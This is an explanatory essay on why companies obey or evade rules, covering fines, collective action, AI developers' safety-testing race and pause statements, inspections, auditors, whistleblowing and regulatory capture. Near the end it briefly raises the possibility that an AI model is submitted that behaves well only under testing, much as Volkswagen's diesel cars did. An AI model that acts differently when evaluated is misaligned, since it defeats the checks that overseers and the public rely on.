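Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found a case where a small fine did damage, whereas in the accounts above it is at worst too small to matter. They studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late and a teacher had to wait with the children. According to an earlier draft of the paper, they counted late parents for four weeks before introducing a fine, which lasted twelve weeks. Six centres charged 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parent was more than ten minutes late, and the other four had no fine.

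Lateness at the six centres rose, settled at nearly twice its old level, and did not fall when the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teacher late, and the fine turned her time into a service they could buy. Another is that parents had not known how the centre would react to persistent lateness, and they learned from the 10-shekel fine that the worst they faced was a small charge.

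The guilt explanation fits companies poorly. A parent has to face the teacher, while the managers of a chemical plant may never meet the people who breathe its emissions. Companies also employ people to compare costs, so they don't need a fine to make them think about compliance that way. The direct evidence points the other way too, since the mills cut their discharges after fines and Florida's plants improved when penalties rose.

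The explanation about information applies better to companies. A company unsure how a regulator will respond to a violation may be cautious, and a token fine removes that doubt. Meta staff could compare revenue from scam advertisements with an expected penalty of up to $1 billion because they thought they knew the largest penalty they faced. Harrington's watched group avoids this problem because the first small fine is a warning of larger ones, whereas the fine in Haifa did not rise for repeat violations.

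### What happens to the law's message inside a company

Some legal scholars have proposed that if law works partly by condemning misconduct, governments could rely more on condemnation and spend less on punishment. *Battle for our Souls*, by Arlen and Kornhauser, argues that this approach fails for crimes that employees commit for their company.

They accept that people care about being ethical and about appearing ethical to others. But most ethical decisions at work are quick and intuitive, and intuition tends to favour self-interest. People are also good at finding an innocent description of what they want to do. The law's condemnation affects such a decision only if the person has it clearly in mind when choosing, and the company largely controls whether that happens.

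In a shorter account, Arlen and Kornhauser describe how companies weaken the message, sometimes without meaning to. They encourage loyalty to the team, so an employee who breaks the law for the team's sake feels generous. Employees know the colleague who needs the sale but may never meet the victim. Deadlines leave them no time to think. When managers forgive a star performer who breaks the rules, other employees learn that good results excuse misconduct. When a group makes the decision, no member feels much guilt.

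Creating a workplace where the law's message reaches employees costs money, and a company that profits from misconduct has no financial reason to do it. Arlen and Kornhauser therefore conclude that companies must be liable for all their employees' crimes, with sanctions that remove all the profit, and that employees must face a substantial risk of conviction. They oppose letting a good compliance programme excuse a company, since a line manager can undo the programme with a few remarks about targets. Like Arlen's earlier work with Kraakman, their scheme reduces penalties for companies that report themselves, so it faces Admati and colleagues' objection that a discount also makes the crime cheaper.

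Sanctions that remove all the profit would deter a calculating company by themselves. The moral message adds most among employees, who don't weigh profits against penalties as the company does. An employee may ignore a small chance of prison but still refuse to do something that everyone around him regards as shameful.

Arlen and Kornhauser based their argument on psychological studies of individuals and did not test it on companies. They argue that the law's message can't reliably deter misconduct when misconduct is profitable, but the message may still work some of the time. Either it or something else must, because many employers pay the minimum wage even when cheating would be profitable. Their account explains why compliance breaks down in a particular sales team better than it explains why compliance holds up in most others.

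### How to tell the explanations apart

Enforcement probably explains most of the compliance at large plants that inspectors visit regularly. The evidence is strongest there, and Harrington's theory explains why violators in Florida improved even when their own penalties had hardly changed, which legitimacy and reputation do not explain. Blundell cautions that other theories could also fit. Tougher enforcement also shows companies that the state takes the rule seriously, which is an expressive effect.

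Weighing the likely penalty explains much less about why companies obey when they could go decades without an inspection, unless managers badly overestimate the risk. Ruling that out would require asking them. A survey of how likely employers think they are to be caught would be cheap, and it would show whether small employers obey out of conscience or because they overestimate that risk.

Withdrawing enforcement would be a more direct test. If a regulator announced that it would stop inspecting for a few years, companies that fear only penalties should start to cheat, while those that accept the rule should keep following it. The test would have to use a rule that costs money to follow every day. Nyborg and Telle point out that keeping emissions down is often cheaper once a firm has installed treatment equipment, so a plant with a working filter might keep using it for reasons unrelated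 to respect for the law.

Researchers can test a law's expressive effect by checking whether companies comply after it passes but before penalties begin, though companies that comply early may simply be preparing. They can test the effect of reputation by comparing violations that carry similar penalties but harm different victims. Testing Arlen and Kornhauser's theory requires evidence from divisions of a single company, which all face the same law and fines. If they are right, divisions whose managers overlook offences by their top salespeople should break the law more often than the others, even when pay is the same.

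## In what sense is law collective action?

An enforced law that binds every competitor lets a company be careful without falling behind a careless rival. A simple game theory model shows how large the penalty has to be for this to work.

### Two developers and a safety test

Suppose companies A and B are about to release competing AI models. Each can either test its model thoroughly or skip the testing and release it months earlier. The table gives their profits in arbitrary units.

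| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **A skips** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

A company that skips safety testing while its rival tests takes the rival's customers. If both skip it, neither gains an advantage, and accidents drive customers away from both.

If B tests, A earns 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. A earns more by skipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skip and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest collective action problem, in which each party gains by defecting but all would be better off if none did.

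Suppose a law punishes skipping, and call the expected penalty e. Skipping then earns 4 − e if the other company tests and 2 − e if it doesn't, while testing still earns 3 or 1. If e is more than 1, testing is each company's best choice whatever the other does, so both test, both earn 3, and nobody pays a fine. If e is only 0.5, skipping still earns more (3.5 against 3, or 1.5 against 1), so both companies keep skipping, and the law makes them slightly poorer without making anyone safer.

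### Wanting a rule and cutting corners without it

In this game, a company does best under a rule that binds only its rival (a payoff of 4), followed by a rule that binds both (3), no rule (2), and a rule that binds only itself (1). So it can sincerely lobby for a rule that binds both companies and still skip testing until that rule takes effect. People may therefore be right both to believe its lobbying and to distrust its conduct.

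In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that repeats the developers' argument that none of them can easily slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, had already mocked Anthropic for a similar request with the words "you want the government to save us from... you" (quoted in Outlook Business). He described the game accurately, but the request is hypocritical only if a company ought to accept the lowest payoff by slowing down alone.

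However, the game gives no reason to take every request for regulation at face value. A company that supports a law with an expected penalty of 0.5 gets credit for being responsible without changing its behavior. Outsiders can learn something from its support only if the penalty and the chance of detection would be high enough to make it change.

Anthropic has also said it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In a single round of the game, nobody should rely on such a conditional offer, because a company whose rival has stopped earns more by carrying on. Verification helps only if the rival can see the breach and respond in time, which takes more than one round.

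### Can rivals restrain themselves?

Companies do interact repeatedly, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, worked out what two profit-maximising developers would do with no government. At every moment, each chooses how fast to develop its model, from a complete pause to top speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than top speed. Whenever the more advanced model is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits.

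If that risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, the leader holds back because it has too much to lose. If it is in between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint is harder when companies can hide what they have built, because a company that cheats can gain a longer lead before its rival notices. A law that only required developers to disclose their internal models could therefore make voluntary restraint easier.

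The risk of disaster can be low enough for companies to race but still too high for most other people. Suppose that two equal companies' profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research. If the risk from racing is the same every year, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that both do better by racing unless the annual chance of disaster is above about 5%. The companies would therefore race at a 4% annual chance of catastrophe, which few people outside them would accept, because they stand to lose only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about the wider losses would find it easier to hold back.

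In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. If the chance of ruin is below about 13%, both players do better when neither develops safely. Companies in that position have no collective action problem to solve, and they won't ask for a law. The public still needs one, because it bears harm that doesn't appear in either company's accounts.

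Even companies that want to restrain each other may not be allowed to. US antitrust law forbids competitors to conspire against trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing the reasons for it. Felstead points out that the firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that would make a pause work are also evidence of an illegal agreement. If Congress required the pause, most of this problem would disappear, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring.

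### Why groups fail to act

The economist Mancur Olson gave the general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people who share an interest won't necessarily act together to pursue it, even if they are all rational and agree about the goal. Social scientists before him had mostly assumed they would. Olson started with a competitive industry, where all the firms want a high price but each gains by selling a little more, and the extra sales drive the price down.

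Olson's explanation depends on what economists call a public good, which is anything that a group can't feasibly withhold from members who didn't pay for it. Clean water in a river is one. Suppose that the factory dumping its waste does $5 million of damage a year to 5,000 households, or $1,000 each, and that a campaign for a law against dumping would cost $500,000. If every household gave $100, each would gain far more than it gave. But one household's $100 is only a five-thousandth of the budget. If the chance of success rises in proportion to the money raised, the gift is worth about 20 cents a year to the household that makes it. So each household waits for the others to give, while the factory, which saves $2 million a year by dumping, can oppose the law on its own.

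Olson argued that in a large group, one household's holding back won't lead others to do the same, because nobody notices one missing contribution. He thought small groups might do better, though they usually stop short of what would be best for them. Large groups need either compulsion or a separate reward for those who contribute. His best example is government. States can appeal to patriotism, a common culture and the obvious value of law and order, yet no major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, so they have to levy taxes.

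In the most literal sense, law is collective action because people jointly fund and direct its enforcement. The 5,000 households can't easily organise a lawsuit, a patrol of the riverbank or a private inspectorate, but as taxpayers they have already paid for courts and inspectors, and as voters they can direct them at the factory.

The theory does not easily explain how the public got pollution laws, since a campaign for a law is also a public good. Part of the answer is that voting takes little effort. Olson added that large pressure groups usually recruit members by offering them something other than lobbying, which is a secondary activity. People may also be less selfish than he assumed. Ostrom, a political scientist who won a Nobel prize for her work on how communities manage shared resources, wrote that his argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The fishing villages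 and irrigation societies she studied have often kept their members to common rules without much help from the state.

### Punishment by the crowd

Law can also organise people who are not officials. Hadfield and Weingast, an economist of law and a political scientist, built a model of the rule of law that requires neither a government that punishes nor a natural willingness to comply. They observe that most theories rely on one or the other.

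Suppose a seller trades repeatedly with two buyers, who each pay $25 in advance for goods that cost $15 to supply, so the seller earns $10 from each. By sending one buyer worthless goods, the seller saves $15. If only the cheated buyer stays away the next time, the seller loses $10 and is still $5 ahead, but if both stay away, the seller loses $20 and ends up $5 behind.

The buyers have to agree on what counts as cheating, which is difficult because a late delivery may ruin a buyer who keeps no stock but hardly matter to one with a full warehouse, and neither can judge the other's complaints. So they need an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. It could be a court, a merchants' guild or village elders, and it does not need police.

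The buyer who lost nothing joins the boycott because staying out would show that it no longer backs the common rules. The seller would then expect no more joint boycotts and could cheat that buyer next. A buyer won't give up purchases to uphold rules that may not protect it later, so the rules have to be public, stable and general.

The model shows that law is possible without a state, though the conditions are demanding. Everyone has to see what the seller did, but outsiders can't see whether a developer skipped its tests. The punishers must also be customers, which rules out most people living downstream of a factory. The model still adds something to an account based on fines, because it shows how a shared standard helps people other than the state to act. Once a law defines proper testing, a bank buying an AI system can put that definition in its contract, an insurer can ask about it,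 and an engineer can refuse to sign a false report. This would be harder if each had their own idea of careful testing.

### Why the public's rule should count

Democratic theories of law explain why a company ought to obey a rule it thinks mistaken, which penalties and boycotts don't. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that people remain free when they obey laws they have made for themselves. The contemporary philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that people need a common rule on, say, how much a factory may discharge, even though they will never agree on the best one, and that voting gives each person's view equal weight. On his view, those who lose the vote and disobey are counting their own opinion for more than everyone else's.

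On this view, a company that dumps its waste and pays the fine has overruled a public decision, and paying the fine doesn't entitle it to do so. Some people inside AI companies reason in the same way. In one of the signatories' comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI's Jason Wolfe writes that democratic processes, not individual labs, should settle the pace of AI progress.

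The argument is weaker when the public has less part in making the law. Agencies write most detailed rules, industries influence many of them, and people abroad whom a product may harm had no vote. The argument would not persuade a pure profit-maximiser in the testing game, though it may persuade the judges, inspectors and compliance staff who apply the rules.

### Unions, boycotts and professions

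Workers, customers and professions also limit companies without passing laws, and they all face the free-rider problem Olson described. A union can stop production, but a worker who pays no dues gets the same wage rise as one who does. Olson concluded that most unions can't survive without some form of compulsory membership. Each customer who joins a boycott gives up something useful for a benefit that everyone shares.

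Professions can enforce their norms more easily, because an engineer or doctor who loses their licence can no longer practise. But a profession may also use its norms to protect its members' income. The US National Society of Professional Engineers once banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that competition on price would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

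AI researchers have no professional licence to lose and mostly no union, though companies compete hard to hire them. According to a count that Mowshowitz reprints, about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the July statement by the evening of July 28. The share was nearly 10% at Anthropic and under 2% at Google DeepMind. Signing committed them to nothing. Refusing to work on a particular model would constrain the companies much more, but it would also be much harder to organise.

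### The data centre votes

Local votes are the collective limit that AI companies have felt most directly. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026), and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures included bans and moratoriums. Voters worried about energy bills, land use and local control, according to Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026).

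Few of these voters had any other way to put pressure on the companies. A vote takes an hour, and its result binds both the company and the neighbours who voted the other way, so nobody has to persuade 5,000 households to contribute. The votes also reached state politics. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how candidates in Texas campaigned on data centres. The state's new senator wants to end the centres' exemption from sales tax, which by one estimate costs Texas almost $3.3 billion.

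Measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents have already organised, so 40 wins out of 41 don't show that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. The votes also govern only where a company may build, not how it tests its models. A company that loses in one town can apply to the next, though each refusal delays it, and it may find fewer towns willing to offer tax breaks.

### Slow laws and unequal voices

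A law may be of little use if the technology changes before it takes effect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that legislation "moves very slowly" while AI advances rapidly (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The evaluation organisation METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double six times in the two years a law might take to pass, so AI systems could then complete tasks about 64 times as long as those the drafters had in mind.

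Legislatures can impose a general duty and leave the details to an agency that updates them, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Amodei has proposed this model for AI. It works only if the agency can hire people who understand the newest systems.

Some officials want companies to fill the gap themselves. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September calls on the leading developers to agree immediately on a common pace, with independent verification, because AI is likely to advance faster than government can respond. But antitrust law may forbid such an agreement, so company lawyers could have good reason to advise against it.

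In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic on its own to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but replies that banks have supervisors only because the government requires them. Evaluators who depend on a company for access and want to work there one day might turn out more like Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Anthropic's commitment shows that a developer will accept some burdens on its own, but letting in evaluators is a much smaller burden than falling behind competitors, and Amodei himself says that limits on speed need the whole industry and the government's support.

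Lawmakers also hear some groups sooner than others. In the river example, the factory has enough at stake to pay for a lobbyist, but no single household does. Olson ended his book with the "forgotten groups", who "suffer in silence" because they never organise. Organised people may have to wait too. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting these projects for years before the November votes. A law that leaves out some of the people companies harm can still deter companies from what it does prohibit, but it has a weaker claim to represent the public.

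### Borders and lawful harm

In the testing game, if a law binds only company A, A tests and earns 1 while B skips testing and earns 4, so the public still gets an untested model. The US Treasury made this argument about countries in September, saying America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). No authority stands above both governments to set an expected penalty, so they would have to rely on a treaty they could verify or on the mutual fear in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which the two economists think may also apply to US-China competition.

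A country can apply its laws to any company that sells to its residents, wherever the company is based. Taiwan's fines made Meta check the identities of advertisers there, although some of the scam advertisements then moved to other countries. This power works best against harm to customers in that country, and is much less useful against a danger that can start anywhere and cross borders, such as an AI system that attacks computers abroad.

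Even a well-enforced law covers only what its drafters thought of. If a statute defines testing as ten particular checks, a profit-maximising company will run those ten and stop, and it can lawfully leave an eleventh danger untested. The data centre projects were also lawful until voters decided otherwise. Collective action usually deals with lawful harm in this way, with people noticing it, objecting and changing the rule. This works tolerably well for noise and electricity bills, which neighbours can see and a later vote can do something about. It would work badly for an accident so large that most of the damage was done before people could change the rule.

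## Which kinds of enforcement change what companies do?

In the testing game, the outcome depended on the size of the expected penalty. It is hard to find out which methods of enforcement make that penalty large enough to change what companies do. Regulators tend to inspect the companies with the most problems, so a simple comparison would make inspections appear to cause accidents.

### Inspections

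Comparing the same company before and after an inspection doesn't solve the problem, because injury rates usually fall back after a sudden rise. An inspection just after a serious accident will therefore seem to have made the workplace safer even if it had no effect.

California avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006, when its workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected ones of similar size in the same industry and region. It counted injuries from workers' compensation claims (insurance claims for people hurt at work). Employers' own injury logs would have been misleading, because inspectors often find them incomplete and order firms to fill them in.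 In the late 1980s the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The improvement lasted at least five years. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Employment and payroll did not detectably change. The estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%.

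Levine (2012) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that an inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. Only about $33,000 of that is insurance cost. The rest is lost production and similar expenses, which he estimated from a survey of business executives. If the savings were anywhere near that large, many firms had been losing money on hazards that a firm calculating as Becker assumed would already have fixed. Levine allows that inspectors may have helped by giving information or by making managers think about safety, so some of the effect may not be deterrence.

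He also called the design the "gold standard", but the US Department of Labor's review of the study rates its causal evidence as only moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew firms to inspect, so they chose the comparison firms themselves and may have included some that the regulator had picked but never inspected.

### Who pays the auditor

Inspectors are expensive, and many governments make companies hire private auditors instead. The Indian state of Gujarat has required this of its more polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. The High Court, which set up the scheme, made rules to keep auditors honest. No firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certificate. But each factory still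 chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, although proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the board on 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the arrangement:

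1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched these checks earned 52,500 rupees, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

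At the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that 93% of chimneys met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% just under it. When the engineers measured, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the engineers' checks. Under the new system, the gap shrank to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the central fund paid them, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

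The plants with the new auditors also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants cut most. The board keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. If the board had never acted on bad reports, honest audits would presumably have made its records more accurate without reducing pollution.

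Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. They think the parts depend on each other. Without the repeat checks, for example, a factory could still bribe an auditor paid by the fund.

### Press releases

An inspection mostly affects the company inspected. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, tried to reach other companies more cheaply by sending press releases to local news outlets and trade publications about any workplace it fined more than $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

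OSHA issued press releases about fines above a cutoff of about $40,000. A workplace fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, so near the cutoff it was largely luck whether a company's name reached the papers. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this to measure how a release affected other workplaces. After a release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). A typical inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at the inspected workplace. Johnson's slides on the study (2022) show that workplaces up to 50 kilometres away improved about three-quarters as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. Johnson estimates that, because a release reaches so many workplaces, it deters as many violations as 210 inspections.

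The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. OSHA did not issue a release for every fine above the cutoff, so Johnson scaled up the difference he saw at the cutoff to estimate the effect of an actual release. One unscaled estimate in the appendix to *Regulation by Shaming* is 0.43 fewer violations, about 19% of the average of 2.29. Its margin of error just includes zero, although the drop was larger and clearer between six and twelve months after the fine.

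After the press releases, companies improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak. If the releases had worked by reminding managers that fines are large, companies should have improved in both places. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity gives workers something to bargain with, so employers fix problems to avoid the publicity. Union members are endangered by violations and can also respond to them. This fits the British evidence on share prices, in which firms suffered reputational losses when they harmed people they did business with.

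### Insiders

Publicity depends on someone discovering the violation. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) read about 800 news articles on each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who exposed them. Employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, non-financial regulators 13%, auditors 10%, and the SEC, which is responsible for policing securities fraud, 7%. The Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* brought Enron's accounting to light before anyone outside the company had heard of Sherron Watkins's warning.

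Most of these people had little to gain. An auditor who exposed a fraud was more likely to lose the client than one who kept quiet. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties. But journalists who broke a fraud story tended to get better jobs afterwards.

Financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, somebody who reports a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The successful claimants in the study collected $46.7 million on average. These rewards are most likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained when the researchers took into account several of the other differences between health care and other industries. In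 an earlier version of the paper, they also found that the rewards did not lead to more frivolous suits.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. A law against retaliation is meant only to leave the employee no worse off, and it doesn't always do that. The study shows that rewards bring frauds to light, which should raise the chance of detection in Becker's rule, but it doesn't measure whether companies then commit fewer frauds.

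### Getting tougher with repeat offenders

The EPA uses a list of high priority violators to make the punishment for a violation depend on the plant's record. The working paper by Blundell and colleagues describes a Texas oil refinery that leaked benzene in 2011 after somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open. The EPA put the refinery on the list. The next year, the refinery received double the usual fine for a small release like others in its past. Closer scrutiny and higher fines continued until it had made two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring equipment, and it came off the list in 2013.

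The refinery's case illustrates Harrington's theory of targeting. The researchers estimated that a typical investment in pollution control is as costly to a plant as a $480,000 fine, far more than any ordinary penalty. The regulator doesn't know how much compliance would cost each plant, but it can escalate, saving heavy fines for plants that haven't fixed their problems.

In the published article, Blundell and colleagues calculated that a regulator without escalation would have to collect about six times as much in fines to hold pollution damage at its present level. In the working paper, making each fine proportional to the damage, the textbook answer, would take about five times as much. Escalating more steeply than the EPA already does would achieve little. These results come from simulations in which plants look ahead and weigh their costs. The EPA has never run the system without escalation,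 though Florida's experience with tougher penalties supports the general picture.

### Start by asking nicely

In *Responsive Regulation*, the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made escalation into a general theory of how to regulate. They pictured the regulator's options as a pyramid, with advice and persuasion at the wide base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties and prosecution, and loss of a licence at the tip. The regulator starts at the bottom and moves up only when a company doesn't respond. Punishing everybody from the start wastes money and antagonises companies that would have complied if asked, while relying on persuasion alone encourages other companies to cheat. Braithwaite argues that companies cooperate at the base because they can see that the regulator is able to escalate to "the tough stuff". Norway's pollution authority, with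 its warning letters, worked in much this way.

A regulator who begins with friendly advice may never go further, an objection Ayres and Braithwaite raise themselves in *Tripartism*. An inspector who deals with the same managers for years and may overlook a lapse can more easily win their cooperation, but is also easier to capture or bribe. Rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion would reduce corruption but destroy that cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite propose bringing in a third party, such as a union or an environmental group, with the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and its own right to take the company to court. The third party can also be captured, or be too hostile for any sensible bargain to survive. Still, Johnson's press releases were effective where a third party of this kind was strong.

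The theory also depends on regulators being able and willing to use the severe penalties at the top of the pyramid, such as withdrawing a licence. Otherwise, they can only keep sending letters. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, concedes that the approach needs a big stick and that "big sticks are expensive".

### One sanction or several?

In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) tried to combine all the research on how laws, inspections, fines and other sanctions affect corporate offending. They found 265 usable studies and calculated 25 average effects. Sixteen of these pointed towards deterrence, but only four of the sixteen were statistically significant. Punitive sanctions by themselves had no consistent effect on managers, companies or regions. The reviewers called the results inconclusive.

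Combining several kinds of sanction worked better, with a significant but small deterrent effect on both individuals and companies. The correlation for companies, based on six studies, was 0.11, so differences in enforcement account for about 1% of the differences in offending. In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues drew on 58 studies and again found that only mixtures worked consistently. They compared this to Braithwaite's approach, though a mixture of sanctions need not start with persuasion or escalate.

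Single sanctions seem to have little effect in this review, although inspections in California and auditors in Gujarat had clear effects. This is partly because regulators punish the worst companies most, which hides deterrence, and most of the reviewed studies could not correct for that. Within the review, older studies and those with weaker designs tended to find more deterrence. Striking results become famous more easily, so the best-known studies may overstate deterrence. The review also averaged results for offences ranging from price-fixing to failing to put up a safety sign, so its average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular programme. Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) later argued in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* that pooling results from such a loosely defined field is itself a problem.

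### Violations that leave no smoke

The successful programmes had a few things in common. Somebody other than the company could check the result, such as an engineer sampling a chimney or an insurer paying a claim. The rules were specific enough for two inspectors to agree on whether a plant had broken them. Companies had something to fear if the results were bad, such as a power cut or an angry union. In most cases the regulator also dealt with hundreds of similar workplaces, year after year.

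Neighbours and satellites cannot detect when a software company keeps data it promised to delete or skips a safety test it told customers it had run. None of these studies covered software companies, so how well their results would apply to them is a matter of judgment.

Ordinary inspections would probably lose the most effectiveness if applied to software. A safety inspector can find an unguarded saw by walking round the workshop, but a software inspector has to ask for records that the company controls, often without knowing which ones exist. Software also has no equivalent of the workers' compensation claim. Somebody harmed by software may never learn which product was responsible, so a regulator could inspect for years without finding out whether the inspections reduced harm.

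The Gujarat reforms should transfer better, at least in part. Test results are easier to recheck, because a second evaluator can run the same test on an identical copy of an AI model, whereas an engineer who returned to a factory ten days later was measuring different smoke. Paying evaluators from a central fund would remove a reason for them to be lenient, and any law that lets AI developers choose and pay their own auditors will create the conflict of interest that Gujarat had. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. With a handful of frontier developers and few people qualified to test their models, an evaluator has reason to avoid offending any of them, even if a lottery assigns the work. Gujarat's auditors could check emissions against a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, but there is no agreed limit on how much a model may help someone build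 a weapon. A company could also submit a version that behaves well only under test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

Publicity would put little extra pressure on the largest software companies, whose lapses already make national news. It might have more effect on small ones that get little attention. The people harmed by either are mostly scattered users who have no union, while the engineers, who have bargaining power, are seldom in danger.

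Escalation suits routine duties, such as reporting incidents or repairing known security holes, where each lapse is minor and the regulator will deal with the company again. But if a first violation could do irreversible harm, the regulator may not get a later chance to be tougher, so it would have to start near the top of the pyramid.

Insiders look like the most promising source of evidence, because even when software leaves nothing for outsiders to see, there are messages, test logs and colleagues who have read them. The American rewards that worked so well are a share of money recovered for the government, but skipping a safety test may not cheat the government of any money. A legislature would therefore have to pay the reward out of fines instead. It would also have to write the duty clearly enough for an engineer to recognise a breach, and pay enough to outweigh what many engineers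 could lose on their shares in the company.

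## How do companies shape the rules that bind them?

The enforcement methods described so far apply to existing rules, but a company can also try to weaken, delay or remove a rule it dislikes. Lobbying for this is legal, and it may cost less than either obeying the rule or paying fines. Suppose a rule costs a company $20 million a year. A campaign with a one in ten chance of removing it is worth an expected $2 million for every year the rule would have lasted. If the campaign succeeds, the company can go back to what it was doing before without breaking the law.

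Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators favour the regulated industry's interests over the public's. It is probably the most serious difficulty for the collective position, because the public can't bind a company with rules that the company writes.

### Five firms against fifty million people

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of how companies shape regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Most economists had previously assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public.

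Suppose a proposed rule would let five firms raise their prices. Together the firms would gain $100 million a year, while 50 million customers would lose $200 million, or $4 each. The rule would fail if everyone understood it and voted on it. But each firm has $20 million at stake, enough to justify hiring lawyers and lobbyists, while each customer has only $4 at stake, which is worth less than the hour it might take to read about the rule. If each firm spent $1 million on its campaign, the customers could match the total with ten cents each, but collecting the money would cost more than it raised. ProMarket (2021), an online economics publication, traces this part of the argument to Olson's theory of collective action.

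Stigler thought most politicians would willingly vote against a rule that favours an industry if doing so got them re-elected. But the industry will work to replace a legislator who refuses it, while hardly any of its customers will know how their legislator voted. A candidate also cannot win office by appealing to people who are mildly annoyed by favours to ten different industries.

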